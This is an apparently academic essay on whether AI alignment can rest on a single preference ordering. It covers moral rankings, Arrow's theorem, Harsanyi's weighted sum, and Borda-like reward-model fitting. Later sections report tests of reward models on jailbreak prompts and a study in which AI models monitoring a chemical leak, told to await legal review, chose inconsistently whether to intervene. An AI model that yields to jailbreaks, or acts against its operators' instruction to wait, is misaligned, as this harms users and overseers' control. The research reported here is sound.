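The third difficulty concerns obligation. Suppose a pill would remove Ana's wish to keep her promise. If the promise matters only because she prefers to keep it, taking the pill would be as good as keeping the promise. Most people would think the pill only made her indifferent to something she still owed. The defender can add that Ana also prefers not to take the pill, but we could then imagine a pill that removes that preference too. The theory never captures her belief that she owes her father something whether or not she cares.

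### Rewriting moral theories as rankings

Some philosophers have done something similar for morality in general. Sen and Williams define consequentialism as the view that people should choose actions by the states of affairs that result. Many moral theories seem to reject this, since they forbid some actions even when those actions would have the best results. To "consequentialise" such a theory is to rank outcomes so that the actions the theory permits are exactly those with the best available outcome.

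Douglas Portmore gives a simple way to turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes. Whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the theory also counts as relevant to how good the outcome is. If lying is wrong, for example, the lie itself counts as a bad feature of the outcome. James Dreier argued in 1993 that this method works for many more theories if the ranking may differ from one agent to another.

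A ban on killing one person to prevent five killings shows why the ranking has to differ from person to person. Suppose Beth could stop five murderers by killing an innocent stranger. If she ranks outcomes by the total number of killings, she should kill, because one is fewer than five. If she counts only killings she commits, she shouldn't. But suppose Beth herself poisoned five people yesterday and can get the antidote only by killing the innocent man who guards it. Killing him would reduce her own killings from five to one, yet most defenders of the ban would still forbid it, so the ranking also has to depend on when she acts.

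| Case | What the ranking counts | Killings if she kills now | Killings if she doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five murderers | All killings | 1 | 5 | Kill |
| Five murderers | Beth's killings | 1 | 0 | Don't kill |
| Five poisonings | Beth's killings | 1 | 5 | Kill |
| Five poisonings | Beth's killings now | 1 | 0 | Don't kill |

With enough relativity, then, a ranking can reproduce the ban. Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that this doesn't make every moral theory consequentialist. He divides consequentialism into three conditions and describes theories that violate each. One condition, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking for everyone because consequentialists tell people to promote a common good. Beth's ranking doesn't meet this condition. Dreier and Portmore would reject the condition, so this part of the dispute is in part about what to call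 consequentialism.

Brown's other conditions exclude some theories even if rankings may vary. One is that there are no moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. On some theories, someone who has made incompatible promises to two people may be in such a dilemma. But in any ranking of a finite set of options, at least one option is best, so maximising always permits something. His remaining condition, dominance, is roughly that a theory's verdicts on different sets of options fit together as choices from one ranking would.

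An example from Joe Horton shows how ordinary moral opinions can fail to fit together in this way. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child and lose both his arms, or save both children and lose both his arms. Many people think he may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but that it would be wrong to save only one. If he could reach only one child, either saving her or doing nothing would be permissible.

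No complete ranking yields all these verdicts. Doing nothing would have to tie with saving one child when he can reach only one, and with saving both when he can reach both. Saving one would then tie with saving both, so it couldn't be wrong. An incomplete ranking does yield the verdicts if saving both is better than saving one and doing nothing is incomparable with either, because Sen's rule of maximisation permits any option unless another available option is better. The argument has the same structure as the small-improvement argument about the two careers, with the second child in place of the raise.

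A defender can often rescue a complete ranking by describing outcomes in more detail. Sen imagined a polite guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but not when it holds one. Her choices look inconsistent until we distinguish taking an apple from taking the last apple. The passer-by's case would need an outcome such as "saving one when he could have saved both". But as with the money pump, if there is no limit on such redescription, almost any set of choices will fit some ranking.

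Even a successful rewriting doesn't explain the ban. Suppose Beth asks why she mustn't kill the guard, and we answer that her current ranking puts an outcome lower if it involves her killing now. She can ask why it does, and the only answer is that killing him would be wrong. We built the ranking from the ban, so the ranking can't justify the ban. Mark Schroeder adds that people understand what it means for an outcome to be better, or better for someone, but have no independent grasp of "better relative to Beth". The phrase can't mean "better for Beth", since killing the guard might be very much in her interest.

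Portmore replies that the ranking represents what Beth has most reason to prefer. He thinks this preserves the attractive idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to want. But what Beth has most reason to prefer may differ from what she does prefer. She may desperately want the five to survive, whatever happens to the guard. So even on Portmore's view, her actual preferences don't make the killing right or wrong.

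Rewriting a prohibition as a ranking can still be useful, especially for questions about risk. If killing an innocent person is infinitely worse than anything else, nobody may drive to work, because driving carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If it is only very bad, preventing enough other deaths could justify it. Anyone who defends the ban and puts numbers in the ranking has to choose between these options, which are easy to overlook in a flat prohibition.

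### Starting from norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong place to start, and propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The program that checks prescriptions at Ana's hospital should flag a dangerous dose even if doctor and patient both prefer it. An assistant that books her holidays can mostly follow her preferences.

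This would change what developers ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that when developers pool comparisons in the usual way, they can mistake a judgement about one norm, such as whether an answer is harmful, for an overall preference. A rater could find an answer dull and still judge that an honest assistant should write it.

Roles can also be unjust. The standards for a good debt collector may include frightening people, and someone who meets those standards perfectly may be acting badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore add that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the norms. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could agree to live under. Ana's father would then have a say in what her assistant may do to him, which he might not have if the assistant followed only her preferences.

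*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by two of the same researchers and a larger group of co-authors, goes further and calls for AI systems and institutions to represent people's values and norms in a structured way. It argues that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Economists can try to remove such influences from the ranking, but they then have to decide which information and circumstances matter, and the paper points out that they can't learn this from a ranking.

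They also argue that rankings leave out reasons. One community may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another restricts harmful speech to protect people's dignity. Each can criticise the other's argument, but a record of their preferences shows only that they rank the two policies differently, as if the disagreement were a matter of taste. Similarly, when a society comes to reject slavery, its preference ordering changes, but the ordering doesn't show that the change is progress.

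Some AI developers already write values down as lists of principles for a system to interpret. Edelman and colleagues think this is also inadequate, because plain text doesn't settle what a value is or how one principle bears on another. For example, a moderation system that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who use the word about themselves. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people say. An assistant that used such a model might learn that someone asking about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

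The comparison with grammar makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is. Thick models are meant to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. Someone has to draw that line, and people who disagree about religion or ambition will draw it differently. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their criticism of preferences is stronger than their case that thick models would do better.

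Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject negotiation as a foundation because people who approve of corruption or prejudice may agree on it. They propose fixed standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Within those limits, an AI system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, and it should adapt to people's customs and to their views on questions such as how to weigh growth against conservation. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would make him more likely to take his medicine.

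Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 68% of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. The second figure is weak evidence, because someone can think bribery works and still disapprove of it. But they also report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say it is never justifiable to accept a bribe, which is closer to a judgement about right and wrong. People who want AI systems to reflect everyone's values therefore have a reason to say which values they would leave out.

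The fixed standards don't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They define lawfulness as applying rules predictably and uniformly, so that it doesn't depend on what any particular statute requires. But a state could enforce caste segregation predictably and uniformly. Accuracy would rule out false claims about a caste's abilities, but it wouldn't rule out a wish to live apart that isn't based on a false belief. To condemn the segregation itself, Kazeev and Phan need a principle about equality, which isn't on their list.

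Kazeev and Phan defend their standards against the charge of cultural bias by arguing that each has an external test. We can compare a claim with reality, and a speaker's words with what she believes. These tests can identify false or dishonest statements, but they don't establish that honesty matters more than comfort. To support that ranking, they appeal to what people aspire to on reflection, and to the usefulness of accuracy and honesty for almost any goal. The first appeal relies on idealised preferences again. The second is a conditional argument like Harsanyi's, and accuracy and competence would also be useful to the bully.

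### Who chooses the norms

A preferentist can reply to all these proposals that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, which motives count as values and which standards nobody may override. On this view, whoever decides will choose the norms they prefer, so the proposals replace users' preferences with those of philosophers, companies or committees.

This is partly right. A developer who trains a system to follow "the ideal of a good assistant" may have written that ideal himself, and users may find it harder to challenge than a count of their own preferences. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy at least gives Alice some protection from people who think they know better.

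But it doesn't follow that a norm is only a preference. Two judges may disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, but neither is reporting which verdict she would like. A judge can want to acquit and still conclude from the evidence that she mustn't. People who draw up norms can likewise give reasons that others can examine, and can find that they were wrong. The preferentist's proposal needs the same kind of defence, because somebody has to choose the rule that preferences should decide, and then choose whose preferences count and whether to include the bully's. If choosing a norm makes it a mere preference, then the preferentist's rule is a mere preference too.

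The objection is stronger against the claim that agreement will settle the matter. Ana, her father and her employer may all have a stake in what her assistant does, and may still disagree after hearing one another's reasons. Contractualists often ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, but people who disagree about the rules may also disagree about what is reasonable. If they still need a decision, they have to combine their judgements somehow, even if those judgements are about norms rather than their own preferences.

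## Combining many people's preferences into one ordering

If Ana, her father and her employer still disagree after hearing one another's reasons, they could vote. "Human values" can mean one person's values or everyone's, and a system that serves millions of people needs some way to combine the values of individuals into values for the group. Combining them would be a problem even if everyone had a complete and transitive ranking that anyone could read.

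Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to decide how to spend the pharmacy's spare money. They can hire more staff (x), buy new equipment (y) or open for longer (z).

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Carla | z | x | y |

Ana and Carla prefer x to y, Ana and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Carla prefer z to x. The majority's preferences go in a circle, although nobody's own preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s. The paradox gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the three vote on x against y and then put the winner up against z, z wins. If they start with y against z, x wins, and if they start with z against x, y wins.

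Majority voting doesn't always produce a cycle. Duncan Black showed that it produces a ranking if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from her favourite. People who disagree only about how much to spend on staff will often meet this condition. With three options, the condition requires that nobody ranks the middle one last. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that no line works for Condorcet's example. As the table shows, each option is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

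### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Social Ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a circle |
| Unrestricted Domain | The procedure works whatever rankings people have |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group |
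| Non-Dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's |
| Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two |

Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. For example, majority voting fails Social Ordering, and letting Ana decide everything fails Non-Dictatorship.

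The Borda count fails Independence. With three options, an option gets two points from each person who ranks it first and one point from each person who ranks it second. Suppose 60 people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 people rank B first, C second and A third.

| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
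| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If C drops out, A wins by 60 points to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody ranked C first.

Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings, so they can't reflect how much anyone cares. If Ana barely prefers x to y and Ben badly needs y, their rankings are the same as if Ana badly needed x and Ben barely preferred y. Arrow excluded strength of preference on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view he took from the economics of Pareto, Robbins and Samuelson.

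Measuring each person's utility with gambles shows how strong Ana's preference for x over y is relative to her preference for y over z, but not relative to any of Ben's preferences, because each person's utility has a separate unit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to prove that populist democracy is impossible, while Sen took it to show that rankings provide too little information for good social choices. Sen's reading is more useful to someone designing an AI system, because it suggests adding information beyond rankings. In *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, Lehtinen considers whether one of Arrow's conditions may be unacceptable as a norm, in which case the theorem would have no far-reaching consequences for democracy.

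Independence is the obvious candidate. In the example, the 60 people who like A best rank B second, while the 40 who like B best rank A below C as well. This hints that the 40 care more about the difference between A and B, but Independence forbids using this information. The evidence is weak, though, because C might be almost identical to A.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Economists of Pareto's school had rejected the idea that social welfare is a sum of people's utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form, to be chosen by one's own ethical or political judgement. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed how to get the sum back from three assumptions, without the impartial observer he used elsewhere:

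1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. Society's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

To see why, suppose option x gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, y gives Ana 0 and Ben 10, and z gives each of them 5. Ana is indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, because the toss is also worth 5 to her on average. The same is true of Ben, so society must be indifferent too. Since society's preferences also follow the expected utility theorem, the toss is worth the average of W(x) and W(y). W(z) therefore has to be exactly halfway between W(x) and W(y), and can't be any higher because z is equal. The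 same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and W can only fit them all if it is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. If Ana and Ben both need a medicine and there is only one dose, giving it to Ana may be just as good as giving it to Ben. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the dose to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. If they are right, society's ranking shouldn't satisfy the axiom, even if each person's does.

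Those who accept all three assumptions still have to find the weights. Suppose one option gives Ana a utility of 3 and Ben 0, another gives Ana 0 and Ben 4, and both weights are 1. The sum favours Ben's option. But we can double all of Ana's utilities without changing any of her preferences, and the sum then favours her option by 6 to 4. Halving her weight would undo this, so a weight has no meaning until we fix the units. The theorem guarantees that if society has a ranking of the right kind, some set of weights will reproduce it, but it doesn't determine which ranking society should have. A ranking that gives Ana's utility a weight of 1,000 would also satisfy the assumptions.

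To choose weights, we have to compare people's utilities and then judge how much each person should count. One way to compare them is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This assumes that the gap between the best and worst options is equally large for everyone. If the options are hospital menus, one patient's mild dislike of fish could then count as much as another's dangerous allergy to it.

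Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that the numbers in the sum may not measure welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent preferences between gambles, and those preferences depend partly on how people feel about risk. Suppose Ana and Ben are both cautious, and each one's utility is the square root of their welfare.

| Policy | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total utility |
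|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Harsanyi's sum is higher for Q, but a utilitarian who wants as much welfare as possible would choose P. So even with the right weights, the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. A defender can reply that there is no measure of welfare apart from these utilities. That removes the conflict, but it also makes Ana's attitude to gambling part of what it means for her life to go well.

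### From pairs of responses to one score

A developer who trains a reward model also combines many people's preferences, but without openly choosing weights or a voting rule. An example prompt from Zeng and colleagues asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other in effect suggests telling the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

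The developer fits each response's score r with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisy-choice rule with β set to 1. If response A scores d higher than response B, the formula predicts that a share 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of raters will choose A.

If 60% of raters choose A over B and there are no other responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so the developer can fix one score at zero.

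The developer then trains the AI system to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. The best the system can do is to give each response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is its probability before this training and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. A system that used to give the two responses equally often will now give A about 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred B have almost no effect on what users see.

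The procedure also weights people, even if nobody chooses the weights. Every comparison normally counts the same, so a rater who answers a thousand questions has ten times as much influence as one who answers a hundred.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

In the usual setup, the network is given the prompt and the response but not who judged the response or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context. It includes the rater's identity, but also her mood, the day of the week and the criterion she had in mind. Their analysis therefore applies to a single rater with several values as well as to a crowd.

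They proved that when hidden context affects the answers, the fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda count. They define this as the average probability that a response beats the others, which gives the same order as counting points. This is because, in the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

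Suppose the 60 people who rank A, B, C and the 40 who rank B, C, A are raters.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two win rates add up to 1.2 in both columns, and B's add up to 1.4, so B gets the highest score. The model predicts that most raters would choose B over A, although most raters in its training data chose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

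B is less clearly the wrong answer, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. If that 40% would find A intolerable and the other 60% hardly mind which they get, B is better. If it is the other way round, A is better. People would make the same comparisons in both cases, so the comparisons alone can't show which option is better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this matters. A company trains a chatbot to help with college applications, using feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average but loses four comparisons out of five. If the poorer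 customers gained only 2, mentioning it would be worth −0.4 on average and would still lose four out of five.

So nobody could tell from the comparisons whether to mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. By asking only which response is better, developers exclude information about how strong people's preferences are, which Arrow excluded on principle. They could ask for ratings instead, and averaging these would recover average utility if raters reported their utilities accurately. But they would then have to assume that one rater's 7 means the same as another's, and people with extreme preferences, or who claim to have them, would have more influence.

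If the differences between raters act like random noise with the same spread for every response, the scores fitted to their comparisons rank responses in the same order as average utility. This may be roughly true when raters judge how clearly two answers explain a recipe, but it isn't true of the grant, which divides people far more than most other topics.

The Borda count also rewards insincerity. If the 60 raters who like A best claim to prefer C to B, A still gets 120 points, but B drops to 80 and C rises to 100, so A wins. Raters who want to influence a chatbot about politics or religion would have a reason to do the same.

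The theorem assumes that developers compare every pair of responses equally often, have unlimited data and can give any response any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. If developers rarely show raters C, for example, the result moves towards a straight vote between A and B, which A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's related point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a vast range of responses, which change as developers retrain it. Choosing which responses to compare is therefore part of the voting rule.

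### What a more detailed representation does

To score a response, a network first represents it as a list of numbers. Two responses with the same numbers must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what happens when the representation becomes more detailed. They measure how much worse the scores predict raters' choices than someone who knew exactly what share of raters prefers each response. They show that this shortfall has two parts:

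excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the agreement cost comes from disagreements that no set of scores can reproduce.

Their example has three responses. Two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Suppose the first response is polite, the second is detailed and the third is both. A network that represents only politeness can't distinguish the first from the third, so it has to predict an even split between them. If the network also represents detail, it can tell all three apart, but it still can't give them scores that match the raters' preferences. Each preferred response would have to score log 2 higher than the one it beats. Around the cycle, these gaps would total 3 log 2, but the gaps around any cycle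 of three scores must add up to zero.

With the best-fitting scores, the average losses for each pair of different responses are:

| What the network represents | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Politeness and detail | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The more detailed network sees the disagreement but can do nothing with it. Both networks end up predicting an even split for every pair.

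In general, a richer representation merges fewer responses, so it loses less information. But merging can hide circles, as it did here, and a richer representation reveals them. Dong and colleagues prove that as detail increases, a lower limit on the embedding loss never rises and a lower limit on the agreement cost never falls. They don't prove that the losses themselves always move in opposite directions.

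They tested this on artificial data and three collections of real preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. For the real data, they used two small pretrained networks to represent the text. As the representations grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

A network with a more detailed representation can always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so the best total it can achieve never gets worse. If the total rose in the experiments, the cause was probably how Dong and colleagues fitted or restricted the scores rather than the extra detail. That last finding therefore gives developers little reason to prefer crude representations, but it is a reason not to expect a bigger network to remove disagreement between raters.

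Dong and colleagues also considered training in rounds, where developers refit the network and the system then shifts towards high-scoring responses. They prove that this doesn't reliably reduce either part of the loss. The process can settle only when every response still in use has the same score, and the reward model then no longer ranks anything. In a ten-round test on artificial data, the total loss went up.

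### Keeping several scores

One way to address these problems is to train a separate reward model for each criterion or group. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with data that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

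| Reward model | Comparisons used | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model specialised for helpfulness is bad at scoring safety, and the model specialised for safety is bad at scoring helpfulness. The combined model makes a trade-off between the two that nobody chose. Keeping the models separate would let developers decide openly how much helpfulness to give up for safety. They would still have to decide, because a chatbot can give only one answer at a time. Separate models avoid a single preference ordering during learning, but combining their scores produces one.

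Developers also need to know which criterion each rater used, but often lack this information. The last two rows show what Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for such cases. Their model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were judging by different standards. In one version of the method, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two together. The lower figure shows that the method detected the mixture without any data identifying it.

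They ranked each response by a score near the bottom of its range. Compared with using a single score, this roughly halved how often the model ranked harmful answers higher, with little loss of accuracy. Ranking by the low end still produces a single ordering, though, and it gives most weight to whoever objects most. This suits jailbreaks, where a refusal does little harm, but it could work badly for important, controversial medical questions, where any useful answer might upset someone. The tests also measured only how the reward models ranked answers, not what a chatbot trained on them would do.

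In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the rater answer that two courses of action are incomparable. Their method learns several scores for each course of action, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. A clear preference normally requires one option to be better on every score. The method gives up the single ordering, because it produces a set of policies that no other policy beats on every score. The designers must know how many objectives there are, and somebody has to pick a policy from the set. Drago and colleagues also prove that any model of this kind that treats conflicts sensibly is harder to fit, because the fitting can get stuck on a poor answer.

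### Choosing the voting rule openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. If so, developers can at least choose that rule deliberately. Hollender and Kraiczy, cited by Dong and colleagues, found that reweighting the comparisons can make the fitted scores agree with unanimous preferences, and with the majority's preferences whenever those form a ranking. In the example of the 60 and 40 raters, such a method would put A first.

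This keeps the single ordering and makes it easier to criticise. It doesn't escape Arrow's theorem, so the developers still have to decide which of his conditions to give up. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that such impossibility results can be challenged by assuming that people's utilities are comparable, and that this assumption has inspired a good deal of research on value alignment. But developers then need evidence about how much people care, which a better way of counting comparisons can't provide.

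Another option is to choose at random. Some researchers look for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. In Dong and colleagues' example, this means giving each of the three responses a third of the time, since any alternative would only tie with that mixture. The mixture doesn't put the responses in any order, and none of the three groups of raters loses out entirely. Random choice is tolerable for poems about goldfish, but for a medical question it would mean that two patients with the same symptoms get different advice for no reason.

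Developers can also stop looking for one answer for everyone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) lists three versions of this idea, from work by Sorensen and colleagues. An "Overton" system presents the range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" one adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, and a "distributional" one gives each answer about as often as people in some population would. The steerable version replaces one ordering for everyone with one for each user. That would work well for the tone of an email, but less well when a user's choice affects somebody else. If Ana and her father each had an assistant that followed its own user's ranking, the two assistants would still have to settle where Ana should live.

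### Writing principles instead

Developers can also write principles down and train a system to apply them, as Anthropic did in "Constitutional AI" in 2022. This replaces many raters' unexplained choices with a text that people can read and dispute. But principles of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over a jailbreak just as two raters would. The writers supply an ordering if they rank the principles. Otherwise the system supplies one each time it decides a case, and its orderings may differ between cases.

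Libert and colleagues found a lot of inconsistency of this kind. They put nine leading AI models in three simulated dilemmas. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally relevant, and also varied how much was at stake. Each model faced 10,500 trials. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three dilemmas.

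They chose dilemmas in which either action was morally defensible, so a model that switched between the two wasn't necessarily doing wrong. Three cases are also too few to show how models behave in general. But a ranking of principles matters most in hard cases, and a model whose decision depends on the wording has no stable ranking to apply. Pooled comparisons at least produce one score for each response, even if that score is questionable.

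### People who have no vote

All these methods combine the preferences of people who take part. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that whose preferences count is a question of governance that engineers can't settle alone. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where software trained on biased arrest records helps decide where officers go. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. If nobody from those communities rates the system's output, no choice of weights or voting rule will include their preferences.

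LaCroix would therefore have institutions decide how to set a system's objectives and let affected people contest those objectives. The institutions would then have to combine people's preferences, and a committee that tried to rank every possible outcome would still face Arrow's theorem. But institutions seldom need such a ranking. After hearing from students who depend on the Pell Grant, a regulator could require the college chatbot to mention it, and could change the rule a year later if it proved to be a mistake. The regulator would have to defend that decision, but wouldn't first have to work out how everyone ranks everything a chatbot might say.
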